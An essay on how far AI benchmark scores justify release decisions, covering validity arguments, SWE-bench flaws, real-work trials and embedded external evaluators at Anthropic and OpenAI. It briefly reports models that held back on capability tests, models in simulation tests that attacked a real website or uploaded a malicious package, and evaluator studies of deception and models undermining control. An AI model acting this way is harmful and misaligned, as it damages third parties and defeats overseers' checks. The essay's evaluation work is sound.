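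A test of how well people set up a surgical robot shows how the steps work. Scoring assumes that the recorded score reflects what the person did, and according to *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a checklist of yes-or-no items supports this. Generalization assumes that the score would be much the same with other raters or on another occasion, and the main evidence is how closely independent raters agreed. Extrapolation assumes that people who do well on the test also do well in real operations. The evidence for this was partial, because people used a working robot but their scores agreed only modestly with another measure of robotic skill. The last step is the decision, and the researchers concluded that they had enough evidence to use the test for coaching but not yet for accreditation.

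Even an accurate test can be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala's example is the PSA blood test, which is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Kane (2013) argues more generally in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that evidence for what a score means isn't evidence for acting on it.

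### One benchmark, step by step

Suppose a company wants programmers to be able to accept most of a coding model's changes, so it requires a score of at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified before release. OpenAI has stopped using this benchmark, but it is a good example because researchers have examined it closely.

| Step | What the company assumes | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A change passes the tests if it fixes the problem, and fails if it doesn't | Contradicted: OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 16% of the problems |
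| Generalization | The model would do about as well on similar problems outside the benchmark | Doubtful: the problems come from 12 projects, and models had seen some of them |
| Extrapolation | Programmers would accept the changes that pass | Contradicted: models passed on 56% of METR's sample, but maintainers would have accepted only 21% |
| Decision | A gate at 80% gives better results than a different gate or none | Missing |

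A score on the 500 problems generalizes less reliably than their number suggests, because a model that does well on one problem from a project will probably do well on others from the same project. If the problems were a random sample, a score of 80% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. But if results within a project correlated at just 0.05, and each project supplied the same number of problems, the 500 would give about as much precision as 165 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. A model whose true level was 77% would then pass the 80% gate about 18% of the time, instead of 6%.

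METR's study is the best evidence on extrapolation, but it covered only five models, too few to estimate how many changes maintainers would accept at each score. The company needs that estimate before it can choose a threshold of 80% over 70% or 90%.

The decision step also requires the company to know how much harm each mistake would do. Neither METR nor OpenAI studied this. A model that scores 60% might still save programmers time if they review its work, so blocking it could do more harm than good. The *Standards* give a similar example, in which a school district keeps children with low readiness scores out of kindergarten. The scores may accurately predict who will struggle, but those children might gain the most from going.

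A gate on dangerous abilities needs different evidence, because the developer has to conclude from a low score that a model *can't* do something. That is a stronger claim than saying it usually can. It holds only if the model answered wrongly because it lacked the ability, not because it refused or held back. The developer must also assume that a criminal with better tools and more time would get no further than the testers did.

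### What benchmark makers usually provide

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers shows that researchers rarely check extrapolation. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review also found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests.

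Even the 53.4% is generous, because it counts any evidence, including researchers' own arguments that their design better reflects what users want. The figures are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

Alignment gates also face disagreement over what they should measure. Most of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example. A developer can't show that a test for harmlessness works until it has chosen a definition, and critics can reasonably reject that choice.

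The review covers published research, so it may not describe the tests developers write for their own release decisions. Those tests could be better or worse, and outsiders usually can't check.

### Claiming less

A benchmark with weak evidence can still be useful if people draw modest conclusions from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion needs much more evidence, because mathematical reasoning is an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly.

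Salaudeen and colleagues consider the first conclusion reasonable, partly because they think Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. But the problems are for high school students and don't require it. So even this modest conclusion could be wrong, though anyone can easily check it by giving the model the textbook questions.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend asking whether a benchmark covers the relevant cases, agrees with other trusted measures, captures the intended ability, holds up in other settings, and has good consequences when people use it. How much evidence each question needs depends on the claim. They also note that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so a misleading benchmark could put a model in the wrong legal category.

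Zhu proposes that benchmark makers run two statistical checks. The structural check is whether a group of benchmarks, such as those that imitate paid work, measures something other benchmarks don't. The predictive check is whether several underlying abilities predict scores better than one overall index does. Zhu's economic benchmarks failed the structural check but passed the predictive one.

This can happen if every benchmark depends on the same two abilities, such as knowledge and care in following instructions, but in different proportions. Two numbers then predict scores better than one, but the benchmarks don't fall into distinct groups.

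The structural check would be useful for a danger gate. If a hacking test measures only general capability, the gate will restrict every strong new model, whether or not it is unusually good at hacking. But both checks use only benchmark scores, so a benchmark could pass both and still predict nothing about real use.

### Trying the model on real work

A PhD program can't watch an applicant do two years of research before deciding whether to admit them, but a company can do something close to this with a model. For example, a company considering a new model for answering customers' letters could randomly assign each letter to the old model or the new one, and have staff rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

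The main expense is people's time. If 85% of the old model's replies are acceptable and 90% of the new one's are, the company needs about 700 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes a reply, checking all 1,400 would take one person about three weeks.

If the company also records each model's benchmark scores, as Dartmouth did with SAT scores and grades, it may eventually learn enough to skip some trials.

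Trials are much less useful for rare failures. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous medical advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000. The developer would need about 300,000 conversations without any cases, and someone would have to check them all. If another model checked them and missed half the cases, the developer would need 600,000. A short trial could also miss harms that build up over months.

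Developers cannot test the most dangerous abilities in real trials. For example, they cannot give a model to people who want to make weapons to find out whether it helps them. Simulations are safer, but they can also go wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which models without their usual safeguards reached the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another model uploaded a malicious software package. The same outside partner had built all of these tests.

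Extrapolation will therefore probably remain the weakest step for danger gates. I think developers should leave a wide margin between the score that triggers safeguards and the level they fear, since they can't measure the gap directly.

### Fresh evidence, several measures and secret questions

Evidence about a benchmark also goes out of date. A study of models that score between 30% and 60% can't show what a score of 90% means. A developer could promise to repeat its validation study whenever a new model scores well above the ones already studied.

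These studies need to finish before developers move on to another benchmark. For a coding benchmark, maintainers could review 50 changes by each new model to estimate the acceptance rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would reveal if the benchmark had become badly misleading.

A developer can also use several measures instead of one, though adding more benchmarks may help little. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.5 with how useful a model is. Any two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, but a trial on real work correlates at only 0.3 with a benchmark.

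| Measures used | Variance in usefulness explained |
|---|---|
| One benchmark | 25% |
| Two benchmarks | 28% |
| Twelve benchmarks | 31% |
| One benchmark and one trial | 38% |

In this example, adding one trial is worth more than adding eleven benchmarks.

How the developer combines the results also matters. If a model must pass all twelve benchmarks, and a good model has a 95% chance of passing each one, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Averaging the scores avoids this, but good scores on other tests can then hide a very bad result on one. A sensible compromise is to average the tests of general quality and set separate limits for the few failures that would be unacceptable on their own.

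Withholding questions makes it harder for developers to train on them. A benchmark maker could publish half of its questions and keep the other half secret. If a model scored 85% on 250 public questions and 70% on 250 equally hard secret ones, the gap would be about four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the model had an unfair advantage on the public half. The maker could later replace the secret questions with new ones and publish the old ones so that outsiders could check them for faults.

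Replacing questions takes a lot of work, however. FrontierCode's maintainers spent 40 hours on each task, and at that rate 100 new tasks would take one person about two years. Secrecy also has limits, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers can see every question a tester sends.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't validate a release gate if the evidence stays inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the model may already have caused harm during internal use. Testing only the final version also provides little evidence about whether the company's own monitoring works.

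In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some information.

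Those redactions can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

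The access let METR judge independently whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research.

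OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's work comes closest to validating a release gate. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of results on such tests, so it matters whether they work. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

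OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

### Who checks the evaluators?

Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators can restrain a company at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and only has authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

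According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment apart from free use of its models. METR also said that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, and both facts count against the charge that it is too friendly. The other two complaints are harder to answer. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

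Replacing a score with expert judgment also creates problems. Medical educators face a similar choice between checklists and overall judgments of a trainee. *It does not have to be either or!* describes moving toward overall judgment as entering "a more uncertain territory", though such judgment may be closer to what doctors do in practice. An AI evaluator's overall impression of a model could be as hard to check for bias as a PhD committee's reading of unscored letters and statements.

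Averaging ratings from several experts reduces some of these errors. If half the variance in one expert's ratings reflects real differences between models and half is noise, averaging four independent ratings raises the share that reflects real differences to 80%. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that the experts share. If they all trained at the same few organizations, or all know the people they are evaluating, they may make the same mistakes.

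Under the AERA, APA and NCME rules, testers who rely on expert judges should explain how they chose and trained the judges, whether the judges decided independently, and how much they agreed. AI evaluators could do the same without revealing a company's secrets. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has also stressed the need for tests that a second team can repeat to see whether it gets the same result.

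Evaluators could also forecast a model's failures before each release, such as how often it will exceed its instructions in its first three months of use, and publish the results afterward. Forecasts of major disasters would take far too long to check, because developers release only a few important models a year and disasters should be rare. Checking forecasts of common, minor failures would show much sooner whose judgment deserves trust, though someone who predicts them well might still misjudge serious ones.
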